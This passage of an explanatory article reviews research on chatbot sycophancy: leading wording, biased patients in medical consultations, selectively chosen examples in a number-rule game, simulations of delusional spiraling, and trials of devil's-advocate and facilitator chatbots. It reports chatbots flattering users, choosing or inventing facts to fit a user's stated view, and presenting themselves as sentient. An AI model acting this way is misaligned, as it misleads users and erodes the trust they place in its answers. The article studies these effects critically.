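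The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. The next worst wording, which attributed the wrong answer to an expert, cut it by 16 points. Seo and colleagues attribute the effect of "we" to a sense of unity between the user and the model. A simpler explanation is that the user has already answered the literal question by stating what "we think". The effect may be smaller in ordinary requests, which are rarely worded this way.

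The owner can do the rewriting herself. Instead of writing "I'm convinced that a café on this street will do well", she can ask, "How well would a café on this street be likely to do?" She can ask it in a new conversation so that the chatbot's input doesn't include her earlier enthusiasm. The question also needs neutral wording, because "Wouldn't a café do brilliantly here?" reveals her opinion as clearly as a statement would.

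### Hints in the rest of the request

The details in a request can also favour one answer. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated this with 1,273 questions from a medical exam. GPT-4o mini played the patient, and the model under test had to learn about the case by talking to the patient for three rounds before choosing one of four answers. In the ordinary version, the patient described everything evenly. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, stressed the symptoms that fitted it and played down the rest without leaving them out.

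| | Ordinary patient | Biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |

Guessing would get 25%, so the bias left GPT-3.5 Turbo no more accurate than guessing. The model that lost the least accuracy, o1-mini, was an early reasoning model. All of these models are now old, and most of the newer ones people use today reason before answering, so they may lose less.

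When the six conversational models were wrong, they chose the patient's answer 47% to 81% of the time. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong answers. That comparison exaggerates the patient's influence, because the researchers gave the patient the most plausible wrong answer, which the models would often have chosen anyway. The drop in accuracy is better evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the selective description, because the patient also held firmly to a diagnosis throughout. A patient who only dwells on the symptoms that worry her might do less damage.

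*Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues, presented at the autonomous agents conference AAMAS 2026) compared three kinds of hint. Five models, including GPT-4o, answered 937 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as sport, directions and cause and effect. Each question also appeared with a hint towards the wrong answer: "I think the answer is X", a remark that a recent news article said X, or a remark that everyone else had said X.

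All three hints lowered accuracy, and the user's own opinion lowered it most. The hints lowered accuracy more when they came after the model had answered, which fits the results on objections above. Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o were the least affected.

The researchers also asked models to identify the hints and scored their answers from 0 to 1, penalising both misses and false alarms. The best model scored 1.00 for "everyone else" and 0.91 for the news article, but only 0.12 for the user's opinion, which it usually mistook for neutral wording. The most harmful hint was therefore the hardest to notice, so a user can't rely on a chatbot to tell her that her question is leading.

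When the researchers added a note explaining the bias in the request, accuracy recovered, and for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 it rose above the level without any hint. This may overstate how well warnings work, because every hint pointed to the wrong answer and every question had only two possible answers, so a warning to distrust the hint practically gave away the right one. Zuo and colleagues, whose questions had four possible answers, got much weaker results from telling models to watch for the patient's bias, with accuracy changing by between −2.5 and +7.8 points. Asking the models to consider all relevant medical aspects was more reliable and raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points in every model.

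Some hints in real requests are true. The news article may be right about falling rents, and a chatbot that dismissed everything the café owner had read would be as unhelpful as one that accepted all of it. To see how much a detail changes the answer, she can ask twice in separate conversations, once with the detail and once without it. A change is reasonable if the detail is relevant to the café's chances. If the estimate jumps because she mentioned that all her friends love the idea, she has little reason to trust the higher figure.

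## How one-sided evidence misleads a careful reasoner

A chatbot can mislead a café owner without telling her anything false. Suppose she says that cafés with outdoor tables do well, and it replies with three real, successful cafés that have them. If these had been picked at random from all cafés with outdoor tables, their success would be some evidence for her view. But a chatbot that searched for cafés matching her belief could probably have found three even if outdoor tables made no difference. Careful reasoning won't protect her unless she considers how the chatbot chose its examples.

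### Examples chosen to fit a guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out what happens to a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples are a random sample. They used a version of Wason's number puzzle that also starts with 2-4-6, but the hidden rule is "any even numbers".

Suppose each triple uses only even numbers from 2 to 20. The rule "any even numbers" allows 1,000 triples, because the numbers can repeat and come in any order, while "rises by 2" allows eight, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. A randomly chosen example has a 1 in 8 chance of being 8-10-12 under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one, so seeing it multiplies the odds for the narrow rule by 125. A user who treats the examples as random and starts at 50% should go to 99.2% after one such triple and above 99.99%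 after two, even though the broad rule is true.

Her arithmetic is right for random examples. But if the chatbot picked the triple to fit her guess, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 was 1 in 8 whichever rule is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the triple should not change her confidence in her guess.

Batista and Griffiths also show that such a chatbot brings users no closer to the truth on average. A user's belief in a rule h after seeing 2-4-6 is p(h), and the probability of a triple d under that rule is p(d|h).

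1. The user states a guess, h\*. She states each rule with the probability she gives it, p(h\*).
2. The chatbot draws a triple from p(d|h\*) instead of from the true rule.
3. The user applies Bayes' rule, so her new belief in h is p(d|h) × p(h) ÷ p(d). Here p(d) is how often she expects to see that triple: the sum of p(d|h) × p(h) over all the rules.
4. To average over users, weight each new belief by how often the triple really appears. That is the sum of p(d|h\*) × p(h\*) over all the guesses, which is the same number as p(d). The two cancel, leaving p(d|h) × p(h).
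5. Add this up over all the triples. The probabilities p(d|h) sum to 1, which leaves p(h), the belief that users started with.

Suppose 100 users each give 80% to "rises by 2" and 20% to "any even numbers", which is the true rule. Eighty of them state the narrow rule and get a triple that fits it, which raises their belief in it to 99.8%. The other 20 state the broad rule and get a random even triple, which almost always rules out the narrow one. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 80%, but hardly anyone is in doubt any more, and about 80 people are nearly certain of a false rule. If the chatbot had drawn its triples from the true rule, 99.2% of the users would have seen "rises by 2" refuted.

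More rounds of one-sided evidence mislead an individual user further. Each example d adds log p(d|h) to the score of every rule h. The rule that generated the examples gains the most on average, so it eventually has the highest score. That is the true rule when the examples come from the world, but it is the user's own guess, h\*, when they are drawn from p(d|h\*).

The average stays the same only because users state their guesses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 stated the rule they thought more likely, all would receive rising triples and reach 99.8%, so the average would move away from the truth. The Martingale Score that He and colleagues used on models would not detect the problem in the original case, because nobody could predict from a user's starting belief which way it would change.

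### What happened with real users

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people recruited online, who played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, people saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot supplied the second and third triples, and its instructions varied between groups.

| Condition | Triples the chatbot showed | Found the rule |
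|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "rises by 2" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Its own choice, with instructions to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Default | Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

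These rates are low partly because each person saw only two new triples and could not propose any. Jhaveri and colleagues recount that in Wason's original study, which used a different rule, 21 of 29 people eventually found the rule by testing their own triples.

The default chatbot did far worse than random examples, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the other comparisons are weaker. The confirming and disconfirming groups did not differ significantly, and the difference between default and disconfirming was only just significant in a one-sided test. The default and confirming groups did not differ significantly either, and Batista and Griffiths call them equivalent. But their margin for equivalence was 11.9 percentage points, wider than the 8.2-point difference between default and disconfirming. The default group's poor results suggest that GPT-5.1 tends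 to choose confirming triples unprompted, but the study doesn't report how many of its triples fitted people's guesses.

Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points with confirming triples and 5.4 with the default chatbot, though the difference between the two could be chance. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming triples and 56.8 with random ones. Among people who never found the rule, confidence in their wrong answer rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

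Some people left before the end, and the final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of the random group but only 1.8% of the confirming group. This could make the random group's success rate look too high if the people who were stuck gave up. But even if 16% of that group had left without giving a final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, its success rate would still be about 25%.

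Confidence rose, as the theory predicts, but by much less than it should have for someone who takes the triples as random. For such a person, each triple should have multiplied the odds by more than 100. People who were already confident could not become much more so, and others may have doubted that the triples were random.

A chatbot's choice of facts seems to mislead people more than its praise does. The agreeable chatbot did no worse than the default one. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a separate set of experiments in which one-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Asking a chatbot to drop the compliments may therefore not fix the larger problem of one-sided facts.

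### Why opposition did worse than random examples

People shown disconfirming triples, which were chosen to contradict their guesses, found the rule only half as often as people shown random triples. Batista and Griffiths report no test of this difference, but with roughly 100 people in each group, a 15-percentage-point gap would arise by chance only about once in 100 experiments.

They don't explain it either, so this is an interpretation. A counterexample aimed at one guess can still fit similar guesses. Someone who guesses "rises by 2" and sees 2-8-14 learns she is wrong, but the triple still rises in equal steps, so she may guess that next. If the chatbot then shows 2-4-10, she may settle on "rising even numbers", and the game ends. A random triple such as 14-6-18 refutes all three guesses at once. Of the 1,000 even triples between 2 and 20, only 120 rise, so a random one has an 88% chance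 of refuting all three. The much larger fall in confidence with random triples fits this explanation, because they would have ruled out more of what people believed.

A chatbot playing devil's advocate may have the same weakness. If the café owner says that passing trade will keep her busy, the chatbot may cite a café that failed on a busy street, and she may respond by adding a loyalty card to her plan. A list of the last ten cafés to open in her district, whether or not they survived, could reveal a problem that neither she nor the chatbot had raised.

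### How much an assigned objection should count

A devil's advocate selects evidence as a sycophant does, but against a plan rather than for it. It will object to any plan, so the weight of an objection depends on how much more likely the advocate was to find one this good if the plan were unsound than if it were sound.

Suppose a reasoner is 80% confident in a claim, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a capable advocate gives her an objection to it. If the advocate would find an objection this good 90% of the time when she is wrong and 80% of the time when she is right, her odds become 4 × 0.8/0.9, or about 3.6 to 1, and her confidence should fall only to 78%. If the advocate would find one this good only 30% of the time when she is right, her confidence should fall to 57%.

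The first case is typical of an advocate with plenty to choose from. Suppose any single fact about a café has a 10% chance of looking worrying if the café will succeed and a 30% chance if it will fail. One worrying fact picked at random would lower her confidence that the café will succeed from 80% to 57%. But an advocate that can search 20 independent facts of this kind will find at least one worrying fact 88% of the time if the café will succeed, and almost always if it will fail. The same fact, presented as the result of that search, should lower her confidence only to 78%.

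Some objections are so strong that it hardly matters that they came from a one-sided search. One example is that the rent is more than the café could take in with every seat full. A search would almost never turn up that objection to a sound plan. If the chance of finding it is 0.9 for an unsound plan and 0.01 for a sound one, her belief that the plan is sound should fall to about 4%.

By the same reasoning, a poor objection should make her more confident. In the first example, the advocate fails to find a good objection 10% of the time if she is wrong and 20% of the time if she is right. A failure should therefore raise her belief from 80% to 89%. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, found that many people reason like this without being taught. In their game, a contestant saw five sticks and showed one to a judge. One contestant earned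 a reward if the judge decided that the sticks' average length was above five inches, and a rival earned one if the judge decided it was below. The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show, then acted as judges.

Two thirds of participants expected the contestant to show the strongest evidence first. When they saw a stick that only just supported the contestant's side, they rated that side's chances at 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other participants' average was 50.1.

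A weak objection is reassuring only if the advocate would have found and given a stronger one had it existed. A chatbot that has no information about the owner's street may miss the decisive problem, and one that softens criticism may leave it out, so a vague list of objections should not reassure her much. Testing the chatbot on old plans, as described earlier, gives her a rough idea of how good its objections to a sound plan usually are.

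The number of objections can also be informative. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a "clever arguer" trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but may leave others out. In the comments, Yudkowsky argues that a listener's estimate of the probability that the box contains a diamond should rise with each point and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because stopping shows that he has no more. This doesn't work if the owner asks for exactly five objections, since the chatbot will stop at five anyway. She would learn more by asking for every serious objection, as long as the chatbot doesn't produce about the same number for every plan.

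People often don't discount one-sided evidence enough. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) reports an experiment in which some people read the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute, then predicted how many jurors, who saw both sides, would favour the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had read. They were also more confident than people who had read both sides, but generally less accurate. The owner already knows her own side, but a business partner who reads only the chatbot's objections may become much too pessimistic.

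### When the user and the chatbot influence each other

In a longer conversation, the chatbot's answer affects what the user says next, which affects the chatbot's next answer. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this feedback to study reports of people who became dangerously sure of strange beliefs after talking to chatbots.

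The simulated user starts out giving a true claim a 50% probability. In each of 100 rounds, she calls the claim "true" or "false", choosing each answer with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot sees two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way. Usually it reports one at random. But with some probability, called the sycophancy rate, it says whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent a fact. She then updates by Bayes' rule as if the chatbot always reported one of the two facts at random.

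Each reply multiplies or divides the reasoner's odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once replies supporting it outnumber the rest by 12. This happens in less than 1% of conversations with an honest chatbot. With a fully sycophantic one, it happens in half of them, because her first opinion, which is random, determines the outcome. Even a sycophancy rate of 10% measurably raises the risk. A chatbot that invents facts at random, without regard to her opinion, does less harm than a sycophantic one at every rate.

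Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts lowered the risk but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which of two true facts to present. When the user states the falsehood, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time, while a single fact picked at random supports it 40% of the time. A user who keeps stating the falsehood will therefore see more true facts for it than against it. A chatbot can mislead her in this way even if it cites a real source for every claim.

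The simulations also included an informed user, who knew exactly how the chatbot might choose its replies but had to estimate how often it was sycophantic as she went along. Her risk was much lower, and when the chatbot could invent facts, it was significantly higher than with an honest chatbot only at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%. At higher rates, she noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the replies. Sycophancy was harder to detect when the chatbot could state only true facts, and her risk stayed higher than with an honest chatbot at every rate from 20% up.

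The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" therefore needs qualifying, because the first user calculates perfectly but is wrong about her source. The informed user understands how her source works, which limits how often she can become confident of something false. She begins by treating all sycophancy rates as equally likely, and averaged over those rates, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood can't exceed about 1%. Otherwise, she would be wrong more than 1% of the time when she was 99% sure, which is impossible for an ideal reasoner whose assumptions are correct. Her chance can be higher than the average at particular rates, which explains the increases in the simulations. Chandra and colleagues point out that small increases still matter when a billion people use chatbots.

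### How realistic the assumptions are

The simulation's usefulness depends on how realistic its assumptions are. Chandra and colleagues suggest a sycophancy rate of 50% to 70%, citing SycEval. But most of the changed answers in SycEval corrected a wrong answer, so the test does not measure how often a chatbot supports the user regardless of the facts.

More plausibly, users take replies at face value. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments in which people discussed five questions with an adviser. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong adviser 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one. People could not tell from the conversation alone that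 the advice was bad. These advisers argued for an assigned answer, though, and a user might more easily notice a chatbot that always agrees with her.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot can narrow the gap between the decisions of people who lean in opposite directions. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting earnings and sharing a payment with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a conversation of up to four minutes. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. Yet the gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and answers to questions with a correct solution became more accurate. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the supporting share rose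 to 77% and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose one person thinks 70% of cafés survive and another thinks 40%. A chatbot's own estimate is 50%, but it flatters each person by shifting its answer 10 points toward their view, giving 60% to the first and 40% to the second. If both correct for this and move halfway to 50%, they end up at 60% and 45%, and the gap falls from 30 points to 15. If neither corrects for it, they move halfway to the answers they were given and end up at 65% and 40%, a gap of 25. In this model, the gap widens only if the flattery each person fails to expect is more than half of the original gap, or 15 points here.

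The explanation fits the finding that frequent AI users moved closer together than others did, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The chatbot also gave people useful information, whereas the simulated sycophant's replies don't depend on the truth when it flatters. A few minutes on an unfamiliar task may not resemble weeks of discussing a belief that matters to the user.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined such long conversations in 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. But because the researchers selected people who had reported harm, the logs can't show how often such harm occurs or whether sycophancy caused it. The logs also contain behavior that the simulation leaves out. For example, the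 chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and such messages were more common in longer conversations.

Knowing about sycophancy may also protect real people less than it protects the simulated user, who becomes sceptical when agreement is constant. Chandra and colleagues mention two widely reported cases in which users came to suspect the chatbot was flattering them but continued to spiral.

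The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a related model in which the outcome depends partly on how genuine the chatbot's sources are and how much the user enjoys flattery. Adding outside facts to Chandra and colleagues' simulation shows how many the user would need to move towards the truth overall. If she keeps stating the falsehood to a chatbot that is always sycophantic but never invents facts, each reply moves her towards the falsehood by 0.28 of a fact on average (64% minus 36%), and each random outside fact moves her back by 0.2 (60% minus 40%). One outside fact per reply is therefore not enough, but two are. If the chatbot can invent facts, she needs more than five per reply. The café owner could apply this by looking up at least two local cafés for every example the chatbot gives her, choosing them before she knows how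 they did.

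## Trials of challenging chatbots on individuals and groups

A chatbot that challenges people may improve their decisions, or it may only change their opinions or worsen their mood. The café owner could lose confidence in a sound plan and resent the chatbot, or she could enjoy the argument without improving a bad plan. Researchers can tell whether challenge improves decisions only by testing people on questions that have right answers, and most trials so far have measured opinions or satisfaction.

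### Challenging an adviser or the majority

In the main trial of LLM devil's advocates in groups, participants judged whether real criminal defendants had reoffended within two years, a question with a right answer. Chiang and colleagues recruited people online and put them into groups of three. Their results cover 350 people in 120 groups, some of which lost a member. Each member read a short profile of the defendant, including age, race and criminal record, and made a prediction alone. The group then saw the prediction of a computer model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and decided by majority. Correct decisions earned a small bonus.

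The researchers had given RiskComp a blind spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten adult offences from its training data. Each group judged eight defendants, two of whom fit this description. RiskComp was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others, so a group that always followed it would have been correct about 56% of the time.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. The rest each had one of four, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now very old. Two opposed RiskComp's prediction, and two opposed the view that most members had held at the start. In each pair, one advocate posted three short objections at the beginning and nothing after that. The other followed the discussion and replied whenever a member argued for the view it opposed.

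Only the interactive advocate that challenged RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points for a case that half of the groups get right.

This is weak evidence. The margin of error puts the gain anywhere from almost nothing to twice what was measured. Because four advocates were compared with the same control group, the chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test by luck could be as high as 19%. When the researchers compared the two kinds of target directly, the advantage of challenging the adviser fell just short of significance. So it isn't safe to conclude that a challenge works when aimed at an adviser but not at a majority.

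The gain also came mostly from ordinary cases, and the advocate did not reliably help with the defendants in RiskComp's blind spot. Chiang and colleagues point out that the advocate received the predictions but no information about RiskComp's training data, so it could not identify which predictions deserved the most suspicion. The café owner would face the same problem if she asked a chatbot to attack her accountant's sales forecast without explaining how the accountant had made it.

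If the choice of target did matter, several things may explain why. Groups whose interactive advocate challenged RiskComp wrote about 200 more words per discussion than groups without an advocate. In the chat logs, interactive advocates asked members for evidence and corrected misread facts, such as a defendant's age. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate challenged the majority, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that these challenges may have lowered members' confidence and made them less willing to talk. They also suspect that GPT-3.5 could not argue persuasively enough for an unpopular view.

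Another possibility is that the majority was harder to improve on. If each member is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three will be right 65% of the time, compared with RiskComp's 56%. An advocate that opposes the majority would therefore argue against the right answer more often than one that opposes RiskComp. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

The groups that performed best rated their own performance lowest. Members who had the interactive advocate against RiskComp gave themselves an average of 4.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for members whose advocate only posted opening objections to RiskComp. The best-performing groups also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate. Chiang and colleagues think that constant argument made people uncomfortable even as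 it helped them. People who hear an objection to each of their arguments may well feel less competent, whether or not their answers improve. Members' ratings would therefore have been a poor guide to which advocate was most useful in this study.

GPT-3.5 caused some of the irritation by repeating itself and continually asking members to consider information that nobody had given them. One participant suggested that the others ignore it: "Let the devil dance by its own". A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still have to disagree with people, which could itself irritate them.

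### Speaking up for a junior member

No one in those groups was chatting with a boss. *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes a trial in which one member of each group had good reason to keep quiet. The researchers put 96 Koreans into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would supposedly decide whether the junior got a bonus, although everyone received the same pay in the end. Each group had to choose a new team leader and a contractor, with instructions that steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one.

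Each group made two decisions, one without AI and one with GPT-4o in the chat. In some groups, GPT-4o regularly posted its own counterarguments to the view that was winning. In the others, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so the junior could disagree without being blamed.

The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

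| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt pushed to the margins | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied and somewhat less isolated, but juniors did not report feeling safer. One junior said that with the AI also disagreeing, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out". The secret channel, which the researchers designed to protect juniors, made them feel worse on all three measures.

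The interviews suggest why. Juniors had expected their opinions to carry more weight when the AI presented them, but saw the seniors dismiss them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. In Nemeth's experiments, objections helped more when they came from a sincere dissenter than from someone playing a role. Here the objections were sincere, but the listeners thought they came from a machine, and the junior could not defend them without revealing that they were hers.

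The secret channel did not lead juniors to send more messages, and the increase in how much they typed was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, although participation increased according to the paper's summary. Only about a dozen juniors tried each version of the AI, so even the large differences in ratings need to be replicated.

The tasks had no right answer, so the trial can't show whether either version led to better decisions. The AI probably changed few decisions, since the groups followed the seniors' preference 80% of the time. One junior saw little point in the AI if the outcome would be the same. An employee who doubts the café owner's plan might feel better if a chatbot raised objections in the meeting, but passing her own doubts through it could make them easier to dismiss.

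### Sharing facts and using them

The two largest group trials tested facilitators, which manage a discussion without arguing for a side. These trials are still useful because they show which problems a group can have even when everyone is heard.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers gave each member only some of the facts, selected so that Myloria looked best to everyone. Members could discover that Eldoron was the best choice only by pooling their facts.

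The groups had ten minutes to chat. In some, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, encouraged quiet members to say what they knew, and kept a list of pros and cons. Others had a human facilitator, a single reminder to share information, or no help.

| | Every member shared a fact | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by adding up the facts they mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39% | 31% | 60% |
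| One reminder | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o facilitator | 61% | 23% | 63% |

On average, groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. They did not make better decisions, and the differences in the middle column could easily be due to chance.

The last column shows where most of the groups went wrong. With GPT-4o, 63% of groups had mentioned enough facts to identify the best city by simple addition, but only 23% chose it. Members seem to have given too much weight to facts about Myloria, the city each of them had favoured before the discussion. In the researchers' statistical model, a one-point change in Myloria's score affected the choice between Myloria and Eldoron 86% more than a one-point change in Eldoron's score did.

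Alsobay and colleagues did not instruct GPT-4o to question the group's favourite, and they deliberately kept it from recommending a city. A devil's advocate arguing against Myloria might therefore have helped where facilitation failed. The trial had no such condition, so this is a guess, but it fits the murder mystery experiment described earlier, in which groups did much better when one member had to question everyone's assumptions. If the café owner and her partners all prefer the same building before they meet, sharing what each of them knows about it may not be enough.

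The other large trial comes from Google DeepMind. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real money among charities. In each of three rounds, members proposed a split among three charities, discussed it for five minutes and proposed a split again. The researchers gave away $7,200 in total, and groups whose members agreed more closely had more say in where it went.

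In the first study, with 204 people, the facilitator was Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. In the second, 675 people each took part in one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. In one Gemini round, it mainly summarised the discussion. In the other, it monitored the discussion for common failures and intervened when it detected one. It most often flagged agreement that came too soon or without reasons, nearly three times per discussion. This makes this version the closest of the facilitators to a devil's advocate, although it prompted people for reasons and did not argue for the opposite view.

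None of the facilitators significantly increased agreement. It had little room to rise, because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. More agreement would not have meant a better decision, and a good devil's advocate might well reduce it.

The facilitators did change where the money went. Compared with rounds without a facilitator, members gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when Gemini questioned the group and 3.8 points less when it summarised. The larger drop is about a sixth of the average share, which is 33% with three charities in each round. Gemini had no instructions to favour any charity. From the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think that facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. They had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that a chatbot can influence a group's decision just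 by choosing which of the members' statements to repeat.

### Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

Trials on individuals have mostly compared chatbots that support a person's opinion with chatbots that dispute it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three such experiments with 3,285 people, reported in the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* and described in detail by PsyPost. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told it to validate the person's view, told it to question that view and introduce others, or gave it no instructions. A control group chatted with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and had 1,019 people discuss abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The third added Claude and Gemini and tested 1,183 people.

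Opinions shifted slightly, in the expected direction. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than the control group's, while the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The agreeable chatbot also made people 4.04 points more certain.

So far, the claim that disagreeable chatbots make people less extreme has better support than the claim that they make people less certain. The preprint's abstract says that certainty fell with the disagreeable chatbot, and PsyPost repeated this in January 2026. But Iyer's summary, from October 2025, gives a certainty figure only for the agreeable chatbot. Extremity and certainty can change separately, because someone can go from strongly to moderately supporting gun control and be just as sure of her new position.

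The third experiment traced these changes mainly to one-sided facts. When the chatbots supplied no facts, people ended up about equally extreme whether the chatbots validated their views or disagreed with them, so disagreement alone seems to have had little effect on their positions. A chatbot that asks the café owner "Are you sure?" five times will therefore probably move her less than one that tells her how many shops on the street are empty.

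These political questions have no agreed answers, so the experiments can't show whether a less extreme attitude is a better one.

According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to pick a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the person's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular chatbot with its default settings. The study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*.

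People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign of greater mental effort.

People may have put that effort into reconsidering the problem, or they may have put it into defending a position, as people did when they faced a devil's advocate in Nemeth's first experiment. Either could produce longer replies. People's feeling of having learned something is also unreliable evidence, since the groups in Chiang and colleagues' trial misjudged their own performance. Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone handled the relationship better afterward.

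The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and effort. But in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot without instructions did not make people's attitudes significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers. The subject may explain the difference, because developers have worked hard to make chatbots even-handed about politics, while a person describing a quarrel with her partner gives the chatbot only her own side and plenty to sympathise with. The studies also measured different things, so an ordinary chatbot could be as pleasant as a validating one without pushing people's opinions as far. A business plan is probably closer to the quarrel than to gun control, because the café owner is the chatbot's only source and cares about the answer.

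The forecasting trial and Batista and Griffiths' number-rule experiment, both described earlier, measured accuracy, but neither shows that disagreement itself makes a person more accurate.

### Who seems biased

People judge disagreeable chatbots more harshly than agreeable ones. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the agreeable ones as unbiased. They also preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose them when given the option. Cheng and colleagues found similar results for advice on personal conflicts.

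The participants were partly right to distrust the disagreeable chatbot, which had instructions to question whatever they believed, but they missed that the agreeable chatbot was just as one-sided. Distrust is therefore poor protection, because it puts the café owner on her guard against a chatbot that lists reasons not to sign the lease but not against one that lists reasons to sign it.

Lee writes that Hall and Hart suspect chatbots are agreeable because people like validation. Their experiment can't show this because it didn't involve training a model.

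People welcome some kinds of challenge. Most participants in Parisi and colleagues' second study preferred having a facilitator. Of those who chose the questioning facilitator, 134 mentioned its questions when explaining why, and one wrote that these "prompted us to think deeper". People who said they cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having no facilitator, though the correlation was modest (−0.32). In Chiang and colleagues' trial, members rated interactive advocates as better and more collaborative than those that posted three objections and then stopped. They gave similar ratings to advocates that challenged RiskComp and advocates that challenged the group's own majority.

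These results may mean that people accept questions more readily than contradiction, and accept both more readily when discussing a stranger's case than their own politics or relationship. No trial has varied the chatbot's approach and the subject separately. The charity groups also had little to argue about, and participants who preferred no facilitator often said that the group already agreed or that the AI interrupted them.

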